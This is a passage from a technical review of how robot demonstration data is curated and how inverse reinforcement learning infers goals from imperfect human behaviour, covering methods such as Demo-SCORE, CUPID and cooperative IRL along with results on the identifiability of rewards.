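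Bedi measured how well each score found the defects by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two clean demonstrations score 9 and 6, and two defective ones score 7 and 2. The clean demonstration scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every defective demonstration ranks above every clean one.

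| Score | AUROC, subtle defects | Success, subtle defects | AUROC, early release | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
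| Entropy | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| No curation | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and marks a recording as an outlier if a few cuts separate it from the rest. Here it used only features of the actions. It found nearly all the subtle defects, and the policy trained on the remaining recordings did almost as well as one trained on clean data. It was barely better than guessing at detecting early releases. Opening the gripper is an ordinary action, and an early release is wrong only because of where the arm is at the time. The two scores that detected early releases, nearest neighbours and trajectory alignment, both use the positions the arm passed through.

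The entropy score rates more varied actions as better, so it ranked every shaky recording above every steady one. The ensemble, which combined entropy with other features of the actions, reversed the order almost as badly.

Finding the defects did not guarantee a better policy. Filtering with nearest neighbours raised success on the early-release data from 36.0% to 48.0%, about 45% of the gain from perfect filtering (Bedi's text gives a third). Trajectory alignment, which compares each recording with the dataset's overall behaviour, had an AUROC only 0.10 lower, but its policy was hardly better than one trained without curation. Bedi suggests that comparing a recording with the whole, mostly clean dataset dilutes the signal, and that comparing it with close neighbours dilutes it less.

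Smoothness gave the lowest success rate, nearly nine points below no curation. Bedi's introduction says that some scores made policies worse, but according to the results section, all these shortfalls were within the variation between seeds. The safer conclusion is that the scores based only on actions didn't help with early releases. Success rates for the subtle defects varied even more, with standard deviations of up to 20 points. This may be why the ensemble matched the success rate without curation despite ranking almost everything backwards.

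This is one author's study of one simple simulated task, with one type of policy and artificial defects. Bedi chose the early release because it would be hard to see in the actions, and that choice partly explains why those scores missed it. A check of whether the object reached the goal would presumably have caught most early releases without any of the seven scores. The audit is most relevant where such a check is missing or unreliable, or where the mistake doesn't change the result.

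### When the unusual demonstration is the useful one

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) uses nearly the opposite standard. It rates a demonstration by the current policy's average loss on that demonstration before training on it. Higher loss counts as better, because the policy has most to learn from demonstrations it predicts badly.

DISEIL uses the policy's errors to decide what to collect next. It starts with a policy trained on 4 to 20 demonstrations and runs it from new starting positions. In each failed run, the program marks the first moment when the loss rises above a threshold and stays there for several steps. It describes that moment by the object's position and angle, its distance to the gripper, and how far the run had progressed. It then groups similar failures and picks the group with the highest loss from among the largest, giving less priority to kinds of failure it has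 recently addressed. A language model writes a request for a demonstration from a suitable starting position, and another program checks that the robot can reach that position and that the policy can't already solve the task from there. The expert gives the demonstration, the policy is retrained, and the cycle repeats.

After 20 added demonstrations, this produced the highest average success rate in all ten simulated settings, with a tie in one. It beat the best alternative by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Goodness ranged from 2.6 to 3.6 across the eight robot settings, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 for the next-best method.

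One of Khanal and colleagues' tests counts against simply looking for high-loss demonstrations. When they dropped the grouping and always chose the failure with the highest loss, goodness barely changed (it rose by 0.02), but success fell by 4.4 points. This suggests that much of the benefit came from covering different kinds of failure, though they ran the test in only three settings and treat it as a first indication.

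DISEIL's standard conflicts directly with ranking demonstrations by agreement. Suppose 99 recordings show an upright can, and in the hundredth the can has fallen over and the operator carefully picks it up from its side. A nearest-neighbour score ranks this recording last. A policy trained on the other 99 predicts the operator's actions badly, so DISEIL's measure ranks the same recording first. If the operator had thrown the can across the room instead, the recording would still be the least typical and the hardest to predict, so both rankings would stay the same and neither score could separate a rare recovery from a blunder.

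The agreement standard relies on the majority being right, while DISEIL relies on the expert being right. Relying on the expert was reasonable in the DISEIL experiments because most of the experts were programs and every demonstration answered a specific request. In old recordings by unknown operators, a high loss could mean either that the policy has something to learn or that the operator made a mistake. Chen and colleagues tested the reverse of DISEIL's measure, giving less weight to demonstrations with a high loss. This helped with peg insertion, but on the Square task success was 79.2%, compared with 79.9% without weighting.

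Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, get further by using the direction of the policy's error as well as a few demonstrations that they already trust. Their method, PICKER, chooses from a large pool of recordings of other tasks to supplement a handful of successful recordings of the new task. For each recorded action, the error $e$ is an arrow from the action the policy predicts to the action the operator took. Training on a recording moves the prediction along that arrow. For a simple linear policy, the benefit that a training step on a candidate brings to a trusted example $j$ is proportional to

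$$\langle \phi(s_j), \phi(s)\rangle \; \cos(e_j, e)\; \lVert e_j\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the policy's internal description of situation $s$. The first factor is large when the policy represents the two situations similarly. The cosine is 1 when the two errors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways, and the remaining factors are the sizes of the errors. PICKER drops the sizes so that large errors don't dominate the choice.

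Suppose a trusted demonstration moves the gripper 2 cm further left than the policy would. In a similar situation, one candidate moves it 3 cm further left than the policy would, and another moves it 3 cm further right. The policy's error is the same size for both candidates, but the cosine is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

In the main test, Jeong and colleagues had five trusted demonstrations for each of ten tasks and selected 450 others from a pool of 4,500. One pretrained model reached 35.3% success with the demonstrations selected using PICKER, 30.9% with a random selection and 30.4% with the entire pool. On a much larger benchmark, every method they tried scored between 17.6% and 19.8%, so the choice of data hardly mattered there.

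### Running the policy and counting successes

Chen and colleagues argue that even experts may not be able to tell which demonstrations a robot can copy reliably. In one of their tasks, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot that tries the same grip tends to drop it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's successes and failures to find demonstrations it can't copy reliably.

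Chen and colleagues first train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving several versions along the way. They run each version on the task repeatedly and record whether each attempt succeeded. For each version except the last, they train a small neural network to predict, from the robot's state at a single moment, whether the attempt was a success. They keep the classifier that best predicts the last version's results, which guards against choosing one that has only learned the quirks of a single version. They then average this classifier's predictions over every moment of each original demonstration, and train a new policy on the demonstrations whose average is above a threshold.

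The simulated dataset for the Square task combined a skilled operator's recordings with successful recordings by scripts that gripped the nut differently. Filtering raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. The rate still reached 92.0% with ten attempts per version to train the classifiers. On four tasks with real robot arms, the gains were between 15 and 40 percentage points, measured over 30 attempts each. Demo-SCORE tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap, even though all of them had succeeded.

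The method needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds, because the classifier has to learn from successes. Chen and colleagues could sometimes get around this requirement by scoring parts of a task. Filtering can also narrow the range of situations the policy learns from, so they recommend it only for the last stage of training.

This kind of classifier finds features that correlate with failure but may not cause it. If operators approached from above mainly when the strawberry was in an awkward position, the position might have caused the failures. Agia and colleagues therefore try to estimate how each demonstration affects the policy. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would be far too slow, so they use influence functions, which estimate from the trained policy how its behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

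Their method, CUPID, also runs the policy and labels each run $\tau$, with $R(\tau) = 1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of a run, and $I$ estimates how much the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in situation $s'$ would rise if the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ had more weight. A demonstration gains points for making the actions in successful runs more likely and loses points for doing the same in failed runs.

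Agia and colleagues report that less than a third of the robomimic data, chosen this way, can be enough to train a state-of-the-art policy. But when Sojib and colleagues compared CUPID with their own score, CUPID's policies averaged 53%, below the 58% for unfiltered data. This doesn't settle which team is right, because their tests differed and researchers often get weaker results from a competitor's method than its inventors did. It does show that using real successes and failures doesn't guarantee a good filter.

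The labels in Demo-SCORE and CUPID record only whether the robot succeeded at its task. If a robot reliably puts a clean bowl away after touching raw food, both methods will tend to keep the demonstrations that taught it to do this.

### Keeping the bad demonstrations and labelling them

Discarding a demonstration also discards whatever was useful in it. A clumsy grip may come before an excellent placement, and even a failure shows how an object moves when the gripper knocks it. Some methods therefore keep all the data and indicate to the learner which parts are better.

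T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give a higher total reward to the better of any two demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour with a high reward, which may turn out better than the best demonstration. A follow-up called D-REX produces the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and ranks the results by assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. This assumption would be wrong if the demonstrator were so poor that random movements would do better.

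A return-conditioned policy takes a run's outcome as an extra input. During training, the input is 1 for actions from successful runs and 0 for actions from failed ones. Operators set it to 1 when they deploy the robot. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the Square task, return conditioning raised success from 79.9% to 87.1%, while filtering raised it to 94.4%. All the original demonstrations had succeeded, so the unreliable grips had the same label as the reliable ones.

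A more detailed label is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is expected to turn out than what usually happens from the same situation. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, use it to weight the cloning loss, so that each recorded pair contributes

$$-\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $V(s)$ is the estimate for the situation in general, and the advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. With $\beta = 0$, all weights are 1 and the method is ordinary behavioural cloning. With $\beta = 3$, the value used in the experiments, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets about 0.22. A good placement can therefore get a large weight even if the grip before it gets a small one.

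Estimating $Q$ and $V$ requires rewards, which most demonstrations don't include. Tanaka and colleagues derive them from the movement. Studies of motor skill have found that practised movements are often well coordinated, meaning that a few patterns describe how all the joints move. Their method, SynIL, scores each short stretch of a recording by how well a few patterns fit it, then trains a network to assign rewards to individual actions so that the rewards add up to the score. An arm that stays still would fit perfectly, so the score also includes a term that favours more movement.

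On robomimic's mixed recordings, this had a far higher success rate than plain cloning: 94.0% against 56.7% on the Can task and 49.3% against 24.0% on Square. It also beat the same algorithm with a true reward of 1 at the end of each successful recording, which succeeded 67.3% and 16.7% of the time. Tanaka and colleagues warn against concluding that coordination is a more correct goal than success. A reward given only at the end is hard to learn from, and they note that a repeated failure can be very well coordinated.

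The recordings for SynIL had no labels, but the method still used outside information to set the weight of the movement term relative to coordination. Tanaka and colleagues chose this weight by hand, picking the value that made their scores agree best with the true rewards in a set of simulated walking and running tasks. They acknowledge that the procedure is therefore not yet free of rewards. They used the same value, 0.05, for the robot arm.

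## Can the standard be inferred from the demonstrations themselves?

An operator who lowers a can gently into a bin two hundred times presumably has a reason. If a program could work out what she was trying to achieve, nobody would need to write the standard down, and the robot might even achieve it better than she does. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer such goals, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total.

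Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it may be hard to write down how to trade off everything a driver cares about. On a road with no recorded demonstrations, knowing what the driver wants would also be more useful than copying her steering.

Treating demonstrations as optimal is a problem because the operators in earlier sections paused, overshot and gripped cans too near the rim. To infer a reward from such behaviour, a program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's desires lead to their actions.

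### Three behavioural models

The usual models all start from the total future reward that each action makes possible. Later rewards normally count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted total a person can expect if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible.

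The optimality model assumes that she always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and assumes that costly ones are rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the expert chooses the best action. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir took a Bayesian approach to the inverse problem. Their program combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to assign a probability to every possible reward function, instead of choosing just one.

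The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the person's policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $H$ measures how unpredictable her choice is, and $\alpha$ is the weight on unpredictability. She behaves as if variety were worth something in itself. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as though she will make no mistakes afterwards. Under maximum causal entropy, she may instead usually head for a place with many decent options over one with a single slightly better option.

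Now suppose that the operator can either lower the can (A) or drop it from a height (B), and that she lowers it in 73% of trials. With only one choice to make, $Q^*$ is just the reward, and the Boltzmann formula gives

$$\beta\,(R_A - R_B) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

If $\beta$ is 1, lowering the can is worth about 1 more to her than dropping it. If $\beta$ is 2, the difference is about 0.5. If $\beta$ is −1, meaning she tends to do what she likes less, the difference is about −1 and she would rather drop it. All three predict 73%, so they fit the recordings equally well. Another thousand trials would give a more precise estimate of the product of $\beta$ and the difference, but we still couldn't determine either one separately.

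The first two answers differ only in their units, but the third reverses the standard. A developer who fixes $\beta$ at a positive value has therefore already assumed that people mostly do what they think is good. The same formula with $\beta = 1$ is the Bradley–Terry model (see the section on preference labels below).

### Ambiguity when the model is right

Even if the operator really does act optimally, many rewards will explain her behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Ng and Russell that describes all of them. Write the rewards of the situations as a list $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under the observed policy, and let $P_a$ be the same table for a person who always takes action $a$. With $I$ for the identity matrix, the policy is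 optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total reward from each situation onwards if the operator continues to act as observed. The inequality requires that no single change of action would lead to a higher total. If the can ends up permanently either in the bin or on the floor, and the operator always chooses the bin, this reduces to $R(\text{bin}) \ge R(\text{floor})$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or −5 and −6.

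A demonstrated choice is consistent with equal rewards for both options, because someone indifferent between them may choose either. Amin and Singh show that no amount of observation can rule out a constant reward. They also show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what is optimal. They regard this as a harmless change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

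A more serious ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer watched, but would lead to different behaviour in another. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square $x$. It may be that only $x$ is rewarding, or that square $y$ is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through $y$ whenever that adds no steps. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls can separate these explanations, which the first maze can't, if the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four.

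With only one environment, an algorithm needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's heuristic is to choose rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty on the size of the rewards so that most are zero. This seems a sensible guess at a likely goal, but it comes from the algorithm's designer rather than the operator.

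A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. An operator who always lowers the can shows only that she prefers to lower it. If she is Boltzmann-rational and sometimes doesn't, how often she lowers it also shows how strong her preference is. A rate of 95% would indicate a preference about three times as strong as a rate of 73%. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model is exactly right, all the rewards that fit the person's policy rank every possible policy in the same order. The remaining ambiguity then makes no practical difference in the environment where the person was observed.

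### What people want and how they fail

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer a person's behavioural model together with her reward. They call her decision process a planner $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy, so it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that it knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly and only has to split it into a planner and a reward such that $p(R) = \pi$.

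Their first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

This is easy to prove and not very worrying by itself. Any set of observations is also compatible with countless absurd theories of physics, and scientists get rid of most of them by preferring simple ones. The important claim in the paper is that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then give three absurd ways to split any policy:

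| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$ | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and moves by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | She wants to make exactly these movements |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | She hates these movements and always makes them |

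Each of these takes only slightly more code than $\pi$ itself. No split can be much shorter than $\pi$, because running the planner on the reward produces $\pi$. The three absurd splits are therefore within some constant $c$ of the simplest split there is. (The second is close to behavioural cloning written as a reward.)

Negating both parts of the true split also gives the same policy. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ produces the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$, and the description grows by two minus signs. This planner is the operator with $\beta = -1$ again.

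The last step is the claim that the true split is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A complete planner would have to get all the numerical details of a person's biases right, and there are many. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, and they sometimes change their own minds.

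Even if this conjecture is false, the true split can be simpler than the absurd splits by at most $c$, because the absurd splits are within $c$ of the minimum. So simplicity can't favour the true split by much. The conjecture is needed only for the stronger claim that simplicity favours the absurd splits.

The constant is a weaker point. It depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true split has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, but they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. In a report published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer of the submitted version noted that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound, but expected the central claim to hold anyway.

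Even a small constant can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so if the two minus signs take ten bits, the mirror image becomes about a thousand times less likely than the true split. The prior might then favor the correct sign, but only because minus signs make the description longer, which has nothing to do with the operator. If describing a person's biases takes thousands of bits, a ten-bit difference would also be too small to help against the absurd splits.

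A robot that acts for the operator needs to know which split is correct, even when all of them predict the same behaviour. If she wants the can lowered and sometimes fumbles, the robot should lower it every time, but if she wants it dropped and usually fails, the robot should drop it every time. The choice doesn't matter when the goal is only prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, observes that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions.

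Asking the demonstrator what she wants can't settle the question by itself, because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that made her act against her wishes could make her misreport them as well. To take her word for it, the observer has to assume that people are mostly sincere and know what they want. Nearly everyone assumes this, probably rightly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody can derive it from behaviour alone. They call such premises normative assumptions and say that people must share some of them, since people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree.

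### How wrong can the model be?

In practice, developers usually assume that the planner follows one of the three standard models, though they know this isn't quite true. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They assume unlimited data and count the inferred reward as right if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter criterion, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

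| Assumed model | Best policies are still right if the demonstrator | Full ranking is still right if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | does not depart from the model at all | no guarantee, even without a departure |
| Boltzmann rationality | takes the best actions most often in every situation | is Boltzmann-rational with a different positive $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | fits the model with a different weight $\alpha$ |

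A program that assumes the Boltzmann model can recover the best policies whatever pattern the operator's mistakes follow, provided that in each situation the best action is still her most frequent one. The theorem also requires that she sometimes takes each of the other actions. Systematic mistakes can make a worse action the most frequent. If she is always in a hurry and drops the can 60% of the time, although she thinks she should lower it, the program will infer that she prefers dropping it, and more recordings will strengthen that inference.

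Getting the full ranking right requires a much stronger assumption, that $\beta$ is the same in every situation. Suppose the operator lowers a glass 95% of the time and a can 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ throughout, the program infers that gentleness matters three times as much for the glass. But she may care equally about both and be more attentive when she is holding glass. The program would lower both objects either way, but it would overestimate how much time she is willing to spend on the glass.

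Skalse and Abate find even less tolerance for errors in the discount factor or in the dynamics, meaning the observer's beliefs about where each action leads. In the 2023 paper, they prove that nearly all natural models need both to be exactly right to guarantee even that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* shows that small errors can have large effects, although they had presumed otherwise in 2023. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when they are opposites. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

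A bonus that has no effect on behaviour shows why. Suppose each situation $s$ has an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel except for the starting value, which is the same whatever the person does, so no observation can reveal $\Phi$. But they cancel only if the $\gamma$ in the formula is the true discount factor. If the observer assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, every arrival in a situation adds 0.01 times its $\Phi$ to the reward. Where $\Phi$ is 1,000, that adds 10, which outweighs a reward of 1 for getting the can into the bin.

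An algorithm biased toward small rewards is unlikely to choose a reward function with a hidden bonus of 1,000, so the theorem doesn't show that a slightly wrong discount factor usually ruins the result. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, but the developer must then be sure that the restricted set still includes the true one. The discount factor is also hard to determine, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

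Another theorem in the same paper shows that under any continuous model, such as Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. A small error in the observed behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference. For example, an operator who lowers the can 50.1% of the time prefers lowering it, while one who lowers it 49.9% of the time prefers dropping it. With $\beta = 1$, the reward differences are 0.004 and −0.004, and after rescaling the two rewards are exact opposites. This is a worst case, because the operator is almost indifferent. For the operator at 73%, recording 72% by mistake would only reduce the inferred difference from 0.99 to 0.94.

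These statements describe what a method can guarantee, and it may perform better in ordinary use. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues with many models from behavioural psychology. In those experiments, wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

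One of the main reasons to infer a reward is to use it somewhere new, and Skalse and Abate's results weaken that reason too. In the 2023 paper, they show that if the dynamics or the discount factor change after learning, none of the three models can guarantee that the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, even if the model was perfectly accurate. This result again applies when the observer knows nothing about the reward in advance.

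### Watching the person in several environments

Amin and Singh address ambiguity by letting the observer choose the environments. In their most powerful version, the observer can make any action lead to any situation. The observer first compares situations in pairs, by giving the person a choice between staying in one forever and moving to the other. One environment can contain many such pairs, so a knockout tournament quickly finds the best and the worst situation. The observer then compares every other situation with a gamble between those two. If the person is indifferent between staying where she is and taking a gamble with a 30% chance of the best situation and a 70% chance of the worst, her current situation is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

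Each new gamble halves the range of possible values, and all the situations can be tested at once, so the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of situations and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With 100 situations and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough, seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles.

Nobody can move a real person around like this, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred rewards averaged more than 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes and ten settings of the algorithm. They address this by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

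Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for maximum causal entropy, the ambiguity disappears if the observer sees the person act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. The person can also choose actions that make her aims easier to infer, an idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (see the next section).

All these results assume that the behavioural model is right. If a person always chose the worse option, her choices in Amin and Singh's tournaments and gambles would be perfectly consistent, and the algorithm would infer the reverse of her preferences. Observing people in more environments does expose some biases. If no reward except a constant one would make all of a person's choices in different mazes optimal, the observer learns that some of them were mistakes, but not which ones.

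### Learning the biases

Developers can also improve the behavioural model, the other half of the problem, by adding known biases by hand. Skalse and Abate list work on people who discount the future hyperbolically (giving extra weight to the near future) or who are sensitive to risk. A more ambitious approach, which they credit to Shah and colleagues (2019), is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt at this as promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner with many parameters, then adjusts them to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

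This work uses two assumptions. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, which excludes the operator with $\beta = -1$ because the search starts far from her. The other is that the program can learn the planner from examples in which the reward is known. Once it has learned how people fail at tasks with known goals, it can allow for the same failures when the goal is unknown.

Both assumptions are plausible, but neither comes from the behaviour the program is meant to explain. The second also requires somebody who already knows the right reward for some tasks. An experimenter could pay participants for each can they deliver, but the participants might also want to go home early, and might make different mistakes when nobody is paying them. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues inferred the planner and the reward in two separate steps and found significant practical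 difficulties.

### Settling for imitation

Much of this doesn't matter if the robot only has to do as well as the expert. Skalse and Abate say that the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions when the purpose is imitation. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected on similar grounds, writing that researchers already knew their methods might not recover the true reward, but that those methods still perform well enough and come with some guarantees.

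Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Suppose the features are whether the can ends up in the bin, how far it falls and how long the task takes. If the robot matches the operator's average on all three, it earns the same expected reward as she does whatever the weights are, even if they reward dropping the can. The robot can therefore do as well as the operator even if the observer has the weights wrong.

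The developer still has to list the right features. If nobody included how hard the gripper squeezes, a robot could match all three averages and still crush every can. As with other forms of imitation, a robot that matches the operator's averages will match her mistakes too.

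## What should demonstrators be told to do?

Developers can also influence demonstrations by telling demonstrators how to behave. For example, they can ask demonstrators either to just do the task or to teach it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with cooking a chicken. A cook who just wants dinner works as efficiently as she can without contaminating other food. If someone who knows nothing about poultry is watching, she may wash her hands thoroughly and in full view, so that the observer learns to keep raw meat away from the other ingredients.

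### When acting normally is a poor lesson

The methods in the previous section assume that the demonstrator behaves as if nobody were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Neither gets extra reward for teaching or learning, but the person still has a reason to teach, because a robot that knows her preferences will earn more reward for both of them.

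In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot starts out considering every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items of her choice, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's items by 4.1.

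Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert's normal behaviour isn't always the best lesson, even for a robot built to interpret what it sees as normal behaviour. They also simulated a robot that watches one path through a grid and infers which areas are valuable. The expert path went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. An instructive path also visited a second good area. Robots did better after instructive paths across 500 random reward functions, but a program had chosen those paths using a model of how the robot would learn.

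Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this without such knowledge. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For a goal in the upper right, going up first is more informative, because going right first could also lead to the lower right. Two of the goals had a more informative route, and people showing a partner took it in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

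In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Those who were showing wandered over several safe colours and often went back and forth, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showing group's paths. Both groups earned about the same because detours over safe tiles carried no penalty, though an operator's detours would at least take extra time.

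These detours help a learner that infers a reward, but a policy trained by behavioural cloning on the same paths would learn to take the detours too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can have special meaning for a human observer who knows that the demonstrator is trying to communicate. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict them like any other action.

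### When the robot expects a lesson

A robot can learn more from a deliberate lesson if its designers know that the demonstrator is teaching. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) computed solutions to larger versions of the cooperative game. In these solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she ends up better off.

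Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. In their small grid example, a person can reach her goal over grass or along a pavement. The robot knows the pavement is always allowed and has to work out whether the grass is. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If it's allowed, a literal person, who only wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass.

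Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that she is literal, calculates

$$P(\text{grass allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 1} = \tfrac13$$

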